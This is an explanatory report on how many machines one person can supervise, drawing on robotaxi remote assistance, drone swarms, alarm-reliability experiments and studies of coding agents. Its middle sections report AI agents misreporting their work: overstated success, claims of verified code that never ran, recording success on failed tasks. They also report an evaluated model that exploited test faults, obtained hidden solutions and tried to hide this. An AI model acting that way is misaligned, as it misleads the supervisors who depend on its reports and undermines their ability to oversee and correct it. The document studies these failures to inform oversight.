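During the shift with the network failures, several older drones also began to fall in strong wind. The commander's display had stopped receiving the vehicles' position data, and the commander could not order the drones back until the data returned.

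The 3% figure needs caution. Adams and colleagues studied only two commanders, who had both helped develop the system and used its controls for several hours a week. The estimates cover whole shifts, including periods when the network was down and few vehicles were moving. The researchers could not measure visual workload because their eye tracker did not fit under the headset, so they used an average from a model of a different task, in which one person supervised a single simulated aircraft. One of the commanders rated vision as the largest part of the workload, at 35%, and a fixed average cannot rise when a commander has too much to look at, so the method may have missed some overloads. However, stress seems to have raised some estimates.

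The commander also had help. Other team members changed batteries, watched for danger in the field and ran the software that passed on orders. One walked through the launch area with a device that revived drones after simulated hits, and another told the commander which plans and orders to issue. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a different OFFSET team with five roles. Its commander followed the situation without directly commanding the swarm, an operator gave the orders, and a "swarm health engineer" monitored the network and the condition of individual vehicles. The engineer was responsible for the kind of problem that caused the longest overload in the study by Adams and colleagues.

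### Why each machine needs so little time

The robotaxi fleets and the drone swarm share some features that keep the human time per machine short. Each feature reduces a different part of the fan-out sum.

In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, most of the delay came from people not noticing that a drone needed them. A car that requests help removes this delay for every problem it detects. According to Waymo's letter, its cars may request more context even when they could confidently go on. This is practical because each request takes so little of an assistant's time.

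Because the cars can stop safely, the company can plan for a typical busy hour and let some wait when too many need help at once. If Motional's remote staff cannot solve a problem, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone to it. In the swarm, drones that were out of action flew home and landed, so the commander could deal with them later.

Interactions are also short because the machines do most of the planning. A Motional car that encounters an unfamiliar traffic arrangement stops and sends a proposed plan with its request, and the assistant often only has to approve it. May Mobility's staff likewise approve or suggest driving choices. In the swarm, one order could keep many vehicles busy for several minutes, and the commanders' workload rose when they had to specify individual vehicles.

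Finally, each request comes with the information an assistant needs to answer it. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car does, and can see its planned next move. Assistants don't have to remember the car from an earlier request, so they spend little time switching context, and anyone with the right certificate can take the next request. The swarm's commanders lost this advantage when position data stopped arriving, and had to find out what each vehicle was doing before they could decide anything.

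Zoox also tracks how busy its assistants are. When they have too much to do, it takes robotaxis out of service, brings in more staff or moves sessions to another centre.

### The car that asked and got the wrong answer

The outcome can still be wrong when all of these conditions hold. The clearest example is the school-bus incident that Markey's office cites. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of it by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

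Shortly before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop signs out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop signs were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, all with human drivers as far as the account shows, and nobody crashed.

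The car had detected its uncertainty, stopped, and sent a question that anyone could answer in one word. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant got it wrong. Markey's office asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered old pictures. The lack of a licence is a less likely explanation because the assistant was in Michigan, and the office's concern about licences is with Waymo's staff in the Philippines. Old pictures also seem unlikely to be the cause, since the bus was standing still with its signals on.

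A car can refuse dangerous advice most reliably when a person suggests a path, because it can check the path against its surroundings. It is much less protected when the person supplies a fact. The Waymo car requested help with the signals because its own software was uncertain about them, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

A yes-or-no question is quick to answer, but a wrong answer gives no sign of the mistake. An assistant who had to draw a path past the bus might have looked at it longer. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time, and immediately withdraws an assistant's certificate after a mistake. There is no evidence that time pressure played a part in Austin.

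### Cars that did not ask

Assistants can correct only the errors that reach them. School officials in Austin have counted at least 19 cases in which Waymo cars broke the law around school buses, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car had passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In December, Waymo announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles.

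The recall suggests that the cars' own software had misjudged the situation in at least some of these cases, since a software update would not stop assistants from giving wrong answers. The NTSB describes a request for help only in the 12 January case. Passings continued after the update. The school district reported another on 14 January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) covers one on 25 March.

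In other cases, asking a remote assistant could not have helped because there was no time. The NTSB has also described a collision in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour braked but hit a child, who reported minor injuries. An assistant in Michigan called the emergency services afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb. At 17 miles an hour a car covers about 25 feet a second, and an assistant needs several seconds to answer. Waymo says in its letter that remote assistance is not meant to help avoid collisions.

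A company can therefore leave its cars unwatched only if they seldom make serious mistakes without detecting them. Waymo's main evidence is its crash record. By Waymo's own calculation, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers in the same areas. That figure leaves out cases where a car fails to stop for a school bus but hits no one. The Austin school district reported such cases, and the bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles that fail to stop.

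## Do AI agents tell their supervisor when something has gone wrong?

AI agents often do not tell their supervisor when something has gone wrong. Yang and colleagues compared 435 work reports by coding agents with logs of the agents' actions. They found that 162 of the reports (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the log supported. On this evidence, a developer cannot leave coding agents unwatched the way a robotaxi company leaves its cars. But many of these claims concerned small matters, and agents in other tests rarely reported a failure as a success.

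### Where the 37% comes from

The reports come from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions from developers who opted in to a tool that saves their conversations alongside their code. Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random, took one report from each session that had one, and excluded reports that did not describe work on a task. One author compared each report's claims with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted something the records did not establish. A missing test alone was not enough. They left claims undecided where the evidence was missing, so the true share of reports with unfaithful claims may be higher.

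Most individual claims were faithful. The average report made almost six claims that the researchers could classify as faithful or unfaithful, and the scores they published for an automatic checker imply that about one in five of these was unfaithful. Of the 162 reports with unfaithful claims, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

The sample covers mainly one company's models. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used the same collection, Anthropic's Claude models wrote 94.9% of the annotated agent responses. The sessions date from January to April 2026, so they predate the newest models. The developers were early adopters working in public repositories, so teams inside large companies may get different results.

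Developers seem to object to far fewer unfaithful claims than researchers find. Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions, about a quarter of them from SWE-chat, and counted only problems that a developer had complained about or corrected. They found 16,118 such problems, and in 22.58% of them the agent had misreported its own work. That is about 3,600 misreports, or roughly one for every six sessions. Yang and colleagues read only one report per session and found an unfaithful claim in more than a third of the reports. The two samples only partly overlap, and developers may not bother to mention small errors, but many unfaithful claims probably pass without objection.

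### What the false claims are about

Yang and colleagues classified 339 unfaithful claims by type, drawing on faults that agents had admitted when challenged, such as the broken database. Somebody had noticed each of these claims, so the shares below may not hold for the randomly chosen reports.

| Kind of claim | Number (share) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent reported "All changes are in place", but the page still had its old text boxes |
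| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, but it had 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent presented one possible cause of silent audio as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent reported that a fix was in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims fall under two kinds.

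Overstated success, or false success, takes three main forms. In 110 of the claims, the agent had left out part of the job. In 71, the work failed under a condition that the agent had said it covered. In 56, the agent had completed a step but also reported a further effect that did not follow from it. The broken database is an example of the third form.

An agent's report can mislead even when it is based on a real test result. In one case, an agent rebuilt a plugin for a coding tool called OpenCode and tested whether it would start. The test used a stand-in for OpenCode and finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent then reported that the plugin should "start normally", but it hung when the developer tried it immediately afterward. The test had shown only that the plugin could start with the stand-in. Yang and colleagues suggest that a faithful report would have given the result, named the stand-in,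 and added that nobody had yet checked startup in OpenCode itself.

The 37.24% figure covers both minor and serious unfaithful claims. In one of the randomly chosen reports, the agent described a list as having "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a button to load more. A developer could tolerate that error or fix it in a minute. In another case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had passed for an older version that was still running. The new version had not started, so a team relying on the report would have wrongly believed that its users had the fix.

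### What it costs to put a false report right

Yang and colleagues traced 286 of the challenged cases from the original report to the last action that dealt with the problem. On average, the developer sent 4.3 more messages, and the agent spent 12.71 minutes responding and running commands. A few long cases raise these averages. The medians were three messages and 5.57 minutes, and the longest tenth of cases took at least nine messages or more than 32 minutes.

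The minutes measure machine time, not human labour. They leave out the gap between an agent's answer and the developer's next message, when she reads, thinks and tries things out. The message count is more useful for estimating span because each extra message is another interaction.

The false report did not cause all of this effort. In the pull request case, the agent had sent its changes to the wrong copy of the repository, and most of the follow-up went into sending them to the right one, which the agent would have had to do anyway. However, the average covers only problems that a developer caught. A false claim that nobody challenges adds no messages to the session, but it may cause much more work later, for example when another agent builds on it.

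### When the whole task has failed

An agent's report can contain a false claim even when most of the work is good, but it is worse for a supervisor when an agent fails and reports success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often this happens in two sets of test tasks. In both sets, software can check at the end whether the agent completed the task, regardless of what the agent reported.

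The first set, tau2-bench, simulates customer service. An agent might have to change a flight or send a refund, and a program then compares the database with the correct result. Advani collected 9,876 runs from eight families of models and sorted the 1,730 failures by the wording of the agent's last message. A hand check of 200 agreed with his sorting 91.5% of the time. In 36% of the failures, the agent claimed to have done something it had not done. In 44%, it admitted that it could not do the task, passed the customer to a human, or asked whether to go on. The rest were unclear. These agents therefore disclosed failure somewhat more often than they falsely claimed success, which they did in about 6% of all runs.

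The share of failures that were false successes varied greatly between models. It was 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, between 30% and 35% for two Claude models, and 79% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Almost half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks were false successes, compared with only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check independently whether the agent's action had worked. Advani thinks this check may discourage false claims, but only one set of tasks had it, and that set differs from the others in other ways too.

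The chance that a report of success is false depends on how often the agent fails as well as on how honestly it reports. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, about 12% of success claims were false in the airline and retail tasks, and under 1% in telecom. An equally honest agent given harder work would fail more often, so a larger share of its success reports would be false.

In the second set, AppWorld, agents use simulated personal apps such as email, payments and music, and record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Agents had recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the rate is probably lower today. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they always recorded success when they finished, whatever the outcome. Even with better models, a status recorded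 that way would not help a supervisor tell failed runs from successful ones.

### Why a report of failure is better evidence

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, asked coding agents to build or improve another agent from a written description. They compared 61 final reports with the logs, the delivered files and the feedback the coding agents received while working. The coding agents claimed to have finished the job in 40 reports, and the records contradicted nine of these. They admitted partial completion or failure in the other 21, and the records contradicted none of those.

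If the nine contradicted reports had fallen at random among the 61, the chance of all nine being reports of completion would be under 2%. The difference between the two kinds of report is therefore probably real, but with only 21 admissions, the true rate of false admissions could still be as high as about one in eight. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because a report that admits partial work makes a smaller claim, leaving less for the records to contradict.

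In four of the nine cases, the agent reported that its code worked or that it had verified the code, but according to the log, the final version had never run. In another case, a grader gave the agent's web-research program 5 points on both sample tasks, and one round later the agent called the program complete and validated. Another agent reported that two tasks had stayed at zero in every round, but its own record included scores of 36 and 22 for one of them.

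Nine in 40 is a low estimate of how often a success report should worry a supervisor. Wang and colleagues counted a report as false only if it conflicted with the agent's own records. If the product later failed on new cases, they did not count the report as false on that basis alone. In the part of the study where agents built something from nothing, only three of 50 products scored above 50 out of 100 on new cases. Agents claimed completion in 23 reports in that part, so at least 20 of those reports described products that scored 50 or less. Most of those reports may have been accurate about the sample cases the coding agent could see, but the customer would still have received a product that mostly did not work.

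The study also found this fault in existing agent programs after agents added features to them. Of the 33 that could run, 13 at least once reported a result that their own records contradicted.

### Tests that found few false successes

In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave each agent a small repository and a one-line instruction. Each job had a right way to do it, a shortcut that would look finished, and a hidden check. Fourteen combinations of model and surrounding software tried six scenarios three times each. Taking the shortcut and reporting the job as done was rare. Most combinations never did it in 12 attempts, and the worst two, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, did it twice.

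Agents more often failed to report other problems. In some scenarios, the user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six attempts, while Claude Code and three of the models never did. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six attempts in Google's own software and in all six in OpenCode, so the software around a model can change what a supervisor is told. Parikh also compared final messages with command logs to find agents that said tests had passed without running any, left out a destructive command, or changed files and reported almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most combinations of model and software never did.

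Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested four current coding agents on small programs with hidden tests and checked 504 steps of their work. The agent claimed to be finished while its code passed fewer than half of the hidden tests in only 11 steps. All 11 were by Codex, in four repositories that contained a page of coding rules. One rule required a special key for certain payment requests, and Codex applied it to parts of the program that the task had not mentioned. Codex stated the new requirement in its messages, and its own tests passed. Dhuri considers this a defensible reading of the rule and says his hidden tests reflect his own reading. Codex reported its work accurately, but the supervisor would have received a program that she had not asked for.

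These results do not contradict the 37%, because the studies counted different things. Parikh and Dhuri looked for agents that claimed to have finished when they had not, while Yang and colleagues counted any false or unsupported claim in a report. Parikh and Dhuri also used much easier tasks. Dhuri's programs had about 60 to 120 lines in their main file, and without the rules page the agents passed 98% of the hidden tests, so they had few failures to report. Parikh ran each scenario only three times. A developer who gives agents short, clear tasks can probably expect results closer to Parikh's and Dhuri's, while long sessions in large projects are more like those in SWE-chat.

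### When the test is fooled too

An agent can sometimes pass a test without doing the task, so a supervisor who relies on tests instead of the agent's reports can still be misled. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its set of software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same software. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* describes how the model used faults in the test environment, obtained hidden solutions and then tried to conceal this.

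METR uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers neither figure reliable. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, so the post is less likely to exaggerate the problem. Models may also cheat more in tests than in ordinary work, but the example shows how much an estimate of ability can depend on whether evaluators accept apparent successes.

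### Is it getting worse?

Tang and colleagues tracked complaints from February 2025 to April 2026. The number of problems per developer message fell, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. Wrong diagnoses and faulty code became less common among the complaints, which by itself would raise the share of every other problem, including misreporting.

The growth may also reflect a change in how people work. Misreporting made up 26.66% of complaints in command-line sessions, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks, and 20.36% in code editors. The command-line sessions came mostly from the later months. When Tang and colleagues analyzed each setting separately, the share still rose in both, but not by a statistically significant amount, so their data do not show that agents misreport more often than they used to.

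### How often do agents ask?

An agent that is unsure can stop and ask, as a robotaxi does. Dhuri put agents in situations where a destructive command would have got around an obstacle. He turned off the prompts that normally make an agent wait for permission, so any question had to come from the agent itself. In 19 of 30 runs, the agent asked a person before going ahead. It did so in 8 of the 15 runs with the rules page and 11 of the 15 without it. That difference is too small to mean much, and he made most of these counts after he knew which runs had the page. Only one agent tried the destructive command, and a filter blocked it.

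Agents seem less likely to ask when a request is merely vague. In 26.95% of the complaints that Tang and colleagues collected, the agent had misunderstood what the developer wanted, and in 44.10% of those cases the developer had left out something important. One developer who wanted numbered pages asked only for a long list to be split up, and the agent built a page that loads more as the user scrolls, a mistake it could have avoided by asking. But developers also complained about agents that kept asking for confirmation after being told to stop. An agent that asks about everything would also reduce the number of agents its supervisor could handle.

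Agents also seldom correct themselves without prompting. Where the conversation showed how a problem was settled, the agent corrected it unprompted in only 3% of cases and after the developer objected in 91%. Agents did better with commands that failed to run properly, correcting about a fifth of these themselves. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the error messages that such commands produce immediately. When a wrong result produces no error message, a person usually has to point it out.

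### Why agents report success when they have failed

Researchers have proposed three causes, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Tang and colleagues suggest that training favours code that passes tests and answers that sound finished, because honest reporting is harder to measure. They did not test the idea, but two findings make it plausible. When Advani asked other language models to judge whether agents had completed their tasks, confident closing messages swayed the judges whether or not the task had succeeded. Training that relied on such judges would reward confident messages. Yang and colleagues describe a model, trained to simulate the environments agents work in, that learned to add assurances of success to its output. This raised its scores from a judge without making it more accurate. Neither finding shows that the same thing happened to the coding agents in these studies.

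A second proposed explanation is that agents lose track of earlier parts of a long session. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.30% of all complaints, including those not about misreports, to lost context. Lost context could matter more than this figure suggests, because the log did not show the cause of 48.17% of the misreports, and two people who labelled the same complaints agreed on the cause only 65% of the time. In one case from the study by Wang and colleagues, the test software had selected an earlier draft for delivery, but the agent's final report described improvements from a later one. The agent may have confused the two drafts or simply described its latest work.

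The third proposal, weak self-checks, has the most direct support. Logs show agents claiming that code works when the final version has never run, or drawing broad conclusions from a narrow test, as with the OpenCode plugin. In a typical false success in AppWorld, the agent looked up information many times, changed nothing, and then recorded success. More reasoning does not necessarily help. In the reasoning that Qwen3-Max-Thinking produced before its false claims, Advani found arguments for why the action should have worked, but no check that it had. These records show that the agent didn't check its work, but not why it claimed success anyway.

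Wang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of more checking on two tasks, instructing the coding agent to write extra test cases and run its product from start to finish. The average score rose from 39.2 to 48.9 on one task, a change within the normal variation between runs, and hardly changed on the other. With three runs for each task, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. It also measured the quality of the agent's products, not the honesty of its reports.

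## What must a supervisor do when failures arrive marked as successes?

A supervisor rarely has time to check every success her agents report, so she has to choose which to check. Psychologists have studied a similar problem for decades, using alarms that sometimes fail to sound. Their experiments suggest how the reliability of reports affects the number of machines one person can supervise.

### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

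Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* summarises Meyer's distinction between two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is leaving the machine alone when the alarm is silent. False alarms reduce compliance because people learn to respond slowly or not at all (the "cry-wolf" effect). Missed alarms reduce reliance because people go back to watching the raw data, such as the gauges behind the alarm.

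A supervisor can cover many vehicles only by relying on them to ask for help when they need it. Waymo's assistants can serve 43 cars each because nobody watches a car that has not asked. If the assistants stopped relying on this, they would have to check cars that were driving normally, which would take time from other cars.

Wang and colleagues found that AI agents' admissions of failure are more reliable than their claims of success. If a message that an agent is stuck or has failed is treated as an alarm, and a report of success as silence, then agents resemble an alarm that is nearly always right when it sounds but often fails to sound. A supervisor can therefore safely act on an admitted failure, but she cannot safely accept a reported success without checking it.

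### What missed alarms cost

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked student pilots' eyes to see where their attention went. Each of the 39 pilots flew one simulated drone to a series of targets and reported on them, looked for small camouflaged objects on the ground along the way, and watched gauges for system failures. Ten failures occurred, each lasting 30 seconds.

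One group had no alarm, and another had an alarm that was always right. A third group's alarm missed one failure and gave three false alarms, while a fourth group's missed three failures and gave one false alarm. Pilots with a faulty alarm knew which kind of error to expect, but not how often it would happen.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly missed alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
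| Viewing time on the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Viewing time on the ground view | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Ground objects found in quiet periods | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Failures detected in busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time to failures in busy periods | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

Pilots whose alarm missed failures looked at the gauges more than three times as much as those with a perfect alarm, and more than those with no alarm. Yet in busy periods they detected 58% of failures, compared with 92% for pilots with no alarm. They also found fewer objects on the ground, although that difference was only marginally significant.

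A supervisor who did nothing but watch gauges could cover about 17 drones if each took 5.7% of her viewing time, but only five if each took 18.6%. Nobody tested teams of this size, and the pilots may have looked at the gauges more than they needed to, so this is only a rough illustration of how quickly lost reliance can use up a supervisor's capacity.

Compliance was much higher in this group. When the alarm sounded, the pilots looked at the gauges after 4 seconds, as quickly as those with a perfect alarm. Pilots with frequent false alarms took 16 seconds to look, and then spent several more seconds checking whether the failure was real.

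### Are false alarms worse?

*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two similar drone experiments under high workload, with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. False alarms were associated with poorer responses to system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance are relatively independent.

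A later experiment weakened that conclusion. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge. Students whose alarm often sounded falsely did worse on the joystick task even while the alarm was silent, so false alarms damaged their reliance as well as their compliance. They were also worse at detecting failures than students whose alarm missed most failures. The researchers suggest that people notice a false alarm at once and may then distrust the whole system, whereas a miss can pass unnoticed.

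Wickens and Colcombe recommended almost the opposite. Their student pilots, who steered while watching for other aircraft, steered better when the alarm gave four false alarms for every miss than when it made equal numbers of each error. The results may differ because of how often the alarms sounded. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the false-alarm group heard an alarm in 72 of 80 trials, so there were very few silent trials in which to rely on the system. Wickens and Colcombe's alarm sounded for 58 of 80 aircraft and was right more often.

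A 2005 experiment by Levinthal and Wickens compared supervising two drones with supervising four. Dixon and colleagues report that in that experiment, false alarms again disrupted people's other work at least as much as misses did, but Wickens and Colcombe list it among those with a "relatively ambiguous" pattern of results for the other tasks. The evidence on alarm errors therefore comes mostly from people supervising a single simulated drone, and is of little use for estimating how far span would fall.

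These findings are relevant to any software that flags suspicious work reports. A developer who finds that most flags are wrong will probably respond to them more slowly and may also stop trusting unflagged reports.

### When checking seldom finds anything

Students who knew their alarm would miss most failures did not trust it. When it missed one, they accepted its silence only 5% of the time, because they were reading the gauge themselves. But when a machine is nearly always right, people stop checking it because their checks hardly ever find anything. Researchers call this complacency.

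In *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army, Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) link complacency to how much the machine does alone. They use a ten-level scale by Parasuraman and colleagues. At level one the person does everything, and at level ten the computer makes all the decisions and ignores the person, whose job becomes a long watch for rare problems. An agent that works alone and then reports is close to level seven, where the computer acts and informs the person as necessary.

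Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which people supervised a simulated system with an aid that diagnosed faults and was occasionally wrong. The aid improved their diagnoses and left them more time to answer messages, but about half of them followed a wrong diagnosis. Those with the most automation also did worse when they had to work by hand again.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews studies in which developers took similar shortcuts with agents. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its actions, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In other studies, people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experts also trusted AI too much, especially slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer used an agent to write code in an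 unfamiliar language. Someone who runs many sessions probably works outside her field more often, because the agents let her take on jobs she would not have tried alone.

### Why rare faults are easy to miss

Even a checker who never gets bored will miss a larger share of faults when they are rare. Signal detection theory, the mathematics that Dixon and colleagues used to score their students, shows why. Some true reports look suspicious and some false ones look fine, so a checker needs a threshold of suspicion above which she rejects a report. If false reports are rare, most suspicious-looking reports are true, and she makes fewer mistakes overall by rejecting only the worst. If she counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad, the share of false reports she catches is:

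share caught = Φ(d′/2 − ln((1 − p)/p) ÷ d′)

p is the share of reports that are false, d′ measures how well she can tell false reports from true ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses a d′ of 2, about what the students with many false alarms achieved, and assumes she checks 40 reports a day.

| Share of reports that are false | False reports a day | Share she catches | False reports she misses a day |
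|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 14.8 | 77% | 3.4 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 32% | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0.4 | 10% | 0.4 |

As the agents' error rate falls from 37% to 1%, false reports fall by a factor of 37, but the number the supervisor misses falls only by a factor of about nine. This is because her checks now catch very little. She is still better off, but by less than the drop in error rate suggests.

The supervisor can catch more false reports by treating a missed one as worse than an unnecessary rejection. If 5% of reports are false, a checker who counts a miss as 19 times worse would catch 84% of the false ones. She would also send back 16% of the good reports, or about six a day.

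These calculations are for an ideal checker, and a real one also gets tired. It is uncertain how much worse a real checker would do, because much of the theory of vigilance comes from studies of people watching for a single kind of signal. Wohleber (2019) points out in *Vigilance and Automation* that someone supervising several drones must keep switching between tasks, so the theory needs further testing in such work.

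Alarms are also more likely to be false when faults are rare. Wickens and Colcombe's false-alarm-prone system caught 91% of the aircraft on a conflicting course but also sounded for 47% of the harmless ones. Only 28% of its alarms were false, because more than half of the aircraft in the experiment were in conflict. If one aircraft in a hundred were in conflict, 98% of the same system's alarms would be false. Software that flags false work reports would have the same problem. As agents made fewer false reports, a larger share of its flags would be wrong, even if the software had not changed.

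### The hardest work with the least practice

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. Machines take over the routine work and leave people the part that machines cannot do, which is usually the hardest. But the routine work kept people in practice. When the automation fails, operators have to handle a difficult situation with skills they have hardly used, in a system whose current state they have not been following.

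Mitchell and colleagues argue that this applies to AI agents and that the companies building them neglect it. Agent design mostly aims at speed, accuracy and the amount of work done, they write, while users must oversee the agents with little help. They cite studies of skill loss among long-term AI users and reports that developers become distant from the code they have to review. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve.

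Companies commonly train language models on human feedback, so if tired supervisors approve poor work, their approvals could teach later models to produce more of it.

The position paper does not measure whether people catch fewer false reports after months of supervising agents. Some of the evidence comes from developers' own accounts, and some from other tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Bainbridge's argument also applies less to developers who read the agents' code closely, because they are practising much of the skill they need to find a fault. Developers who read only the reports can run the most sessions, but they don't get that practice.

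Mitchell and colleagues want agent software to include deliberate pauses and displays that help people regain their understanding of what the agent is doing. They want employers to teach people to recognise fatigue, rotate them between jobs, and help them keep their skills. Most of these measures take time, so a supervisor who adopts them can run fewer agents.

### Forty reports a day

Suppose a developer's agents send her 40 reports a day and 37% of them contain a false claim, the rate Yang and colleagues found. About 15 reports a day would then contain one. If checking a report takes ten minutes and always catches any false claim, checking all 40 would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. That is most of a working day, not counting the time she spends briefing sessions.

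If she checks a random quarter of the reports instead, she spends 1 hour and 40 minutes. On average she finds 3.7 reports with false claims and misses 11.1.

A supervisor can still estimate roughly how reliable her agents are by checking a random sample of their reports. If 15 of the day's 40 reports contain a false claim, the chance that ten random checks would find none is under 1%. If only two do, she would miss both on more than half of days.

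She can do better by choosing the ten reports according to risk, which depends on how likely a report is to be false and how much harm it would do if it were. Suppose ten of the 40 reports concern work such as changes to the payment system, where an undetected false claim takes two hours to repair. In the other 30 it takes ten minutes. Suppose also that false claims are equally common in both groups.

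| What she checks | Checking time | Reports with false claims missed | Later repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 6 h 40 min | 0 | 0 |
| 10 at random | 1 h 40 min | 11.1 | 6 h 56 min |
| The 10 with most at stake | 1 h 40 min | 11.1 | 1 h 51 min |
| The 10 most suspicious, if 6 contain a false claim | 1 h 40 min | 8.8 | 5 h 30 min |

Checking the reports with the most at stake does not reduce the number of reports with false claims that the supervisor misses, but it cuts repair time by almost three quarters. Checking the most suspicious reports catches more false claims but saves less time, because many of those claims in this example are quick to fix. Suspicious reports might include those that describe code as working when the log shows that the final version never ran.

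A check is worth doing when the chance of a false claim, multiplied by the time lost by missing it, exceeds the time the check takes. If the chance is 37% and a check takes ten minutes, it is worth checking any report where missing a false claim would lose more than 27 minutes. If the chance is 5%, the threshold rises to 200 minutes. Agents that make fewer false claims therefore justify fewer checks, which also gives their supervisor less practice.

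The result depends on the assumed consequences of mistakes, and the real consequences are hard to know in advance. For example, the false "deployed and healthy" report that Yang and colleagues found could have looked routine. The consequences also depend on how soon a mistake is noticed. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, note that errors become apparent quickly in software, whereas legal work needs a qualified person to check it. A mistake that will soon become apparent on its own needs less checking than one that could stay hidden for months.

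A developer who checks only the highest-stakes reports would never find out if the others got worse. She could also check two of the other 30 at random each day. These checks would take 20 minutes and save about seven minutes of repairs, so their main value would be in showing whether the routine reports were getting worse. After ten working days she would have checked 20 of them, enough to notice if the false-claim rate had doubled, but not if it had risen slightly.

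She would need to keep doing this, because the agents change. Richard, Frase and colleagues point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) that people can adjust their reliance on a system only if they know how well it normally performs. An agent that keeps a memory between sessions may behave differently from one week to the next, even if nobody has announced an update.

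## When does checking an agent's work cost as much as doing it?

In the example of forty reports, each check took ten minutes. Checking a code change can take much longer, because a reviewer has to understand the change before deciding whether to accept it.

A remote assistant usually needs to understand very little, such as whether a school bus has its signals on. A developer who reviews a pull request must work out what the change is for, which other parts of the program use the changed code, and which cases the agent missed. The fault may also be outside the changed lines. In the case of the missing database tables, it was in an older routine the agent had not touched, so a reviewer who read only the new lines would probably have approved them.

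### The review ceiling

Review time is how long a person needs to decide whether to accept an agent's output. It limits how much a developer can gain from using agents, and you can calculate that limit with simple arithmetic.

Suppose a task would take her 120 minutes by hand. She gives it to an agent instead, and spends 5 minutes on the brief and 30 minutes on the review. In 30% of cases she finds a problem that costs her another 40 minutes, for example to explain the correction and check the new version. On average, each accepted result then takes 5 + 30 + 0.3 × 40 = 47 minutes of her time. In general:

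greatest speed-up = time to do the task by hand ÷ (briefing + review + chance of rework × rework time)

Here it is 120 ÷ 47, or about 2.6.

The formula does not include the agent's working time. Once she runs enough sessions that a finished one is always waiting, she accepts one result every 47 minutes, whether the agents take ten minutes or ten hours per task, and adding sessions only makes the queue longer. That is about ten results in an eight-hour day, compared with four by hand.

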